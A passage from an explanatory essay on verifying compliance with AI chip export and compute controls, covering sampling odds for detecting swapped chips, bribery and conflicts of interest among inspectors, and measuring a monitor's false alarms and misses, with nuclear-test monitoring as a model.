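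A visit can also be inconclusive, and 14% of the 676 checks were unverified, for example because officers could not find the business or enter the building. A violator would much prefer an unverified result to an unfavourable one, so the regulator has to make not being verified nearly as unattractive. BIS is supposed to put unverified companies on a watch list and propose them for a public list of unverified parties, but according to the audit, staff did not always do so. An inconclusive check could also lead BIS to penalise an innocent company, a risk noted in the bill introduced in the U.S. Congress.

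Inspectors usually have time to examine only a sample. Suppose an operator has sold 50 of its 10,000 chips and put dummies in their place. An inspector who checks 100 chips at random has about a 39% chance of picking at least one dummy. To have a 95% chance, the inspector must check nearly 600. At one minute per chip, that takes almost ten hours, and people get tired and make mistakes reading serial numbers for that long. If they misread one serial number in 500, the sample will usually contain at least one false discrepancy.

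A barcode scanner would prevent most misreadings, but it can't detect a dummy with a genuine label, so the inspector still has to open some of the machines or obtain signed replies from the chips. Splitting the work between fresh teams would reduce fatigue. Having a computer choose which chips to check would prevent inspectors from favouring the racks nearest the door.

Rehman's objection to predictable audits is also a reason not to quote a single detection rate for inspections. An inspector who finds 95% of the missing chips on a surprise visit might find none if the operator has a week's notice and borrows replacements.

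Bribery is harder to include in an error rate because it doesn't happen at random. Suppose 2% of inspectors would take a bribe. If the verifier assigns inspectors at random shortly before each visit, a violator has a 2% chance of getting one who would. If each visit needs two inspectors chosen independently from different organisations, the chance that both would take a bribe is 0.04%. But if the same person inspects a site for years, the operator can find out whether that person would take a bribe before deciding to cheat.

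An operator could also bribe the engineer who sets the monitor's threshold. This might help the operator more than bribing an inspector, because one change could hide violations at every site. The verifier should therefore require at least two people to approve such a change, and should keep a log that none of them can alter.

An inspector can be biased without taking money. BIS has relied partly on staff from the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, to check exported firearms. GAO found no guidance on separating potentially conflicting duties, and concluded that BIS could not be reasonably sure that these staff were qualified or impartial. An AI chip inspector whose main job was to help Nvidia find customers would have a similar conflict.

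### Learning the error rates from experience

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 GPU-hours, a verifier needs about 3,000 GPU-hours of lawful work without an alarm. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs provides that in under two minutes, although the verifier should spread the test over several days to include different kinds of work. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of violations, the verifier needs about 300 realistic violations, all detected. The verifier has to stage these because real violations are too rare.

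Nuclear-test monitoring shows one way to keep finding a system's mistakes after it is in use. Computers at the test-ban treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna combine signals from stations around the world into automatic lists of possible events. Analysts then reject false events, correct the details of others and add events that the software missed, before the centre publishes a reviewed bulletin. Comparing the automatic lists with the bulletin gives a continuing measure of the software's false alarms and its misses, except for events that the analysts also missed.

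Most of these events are earthquakes, so the analysts get far more practice than they would from suspected explosions alone. They can also correct a mistake without sending anyone to the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the treaty would allow on-site inspections of events detected by remote sensors, but that it is not on course to enter into force. Analysts therefore have years of experience working with the software, but no one has used the treaty's inspections to settle a real dispute.

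A compute verifier could adopt the same routine by having analysts review a random sample of unflagged recordings as well as the flagged ones. BIS's targeted checks don't show how many violations occur among the shipments that nobody selected. Random visits would help detect common violations but not very rare ones. If 100 random visits find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of sites are in violation, which could still mean up to about 30 violators among 1,000 sites. A verifier looking for a single violator therefore has to rely mainly on staged tests to measure how much its monitor misses.
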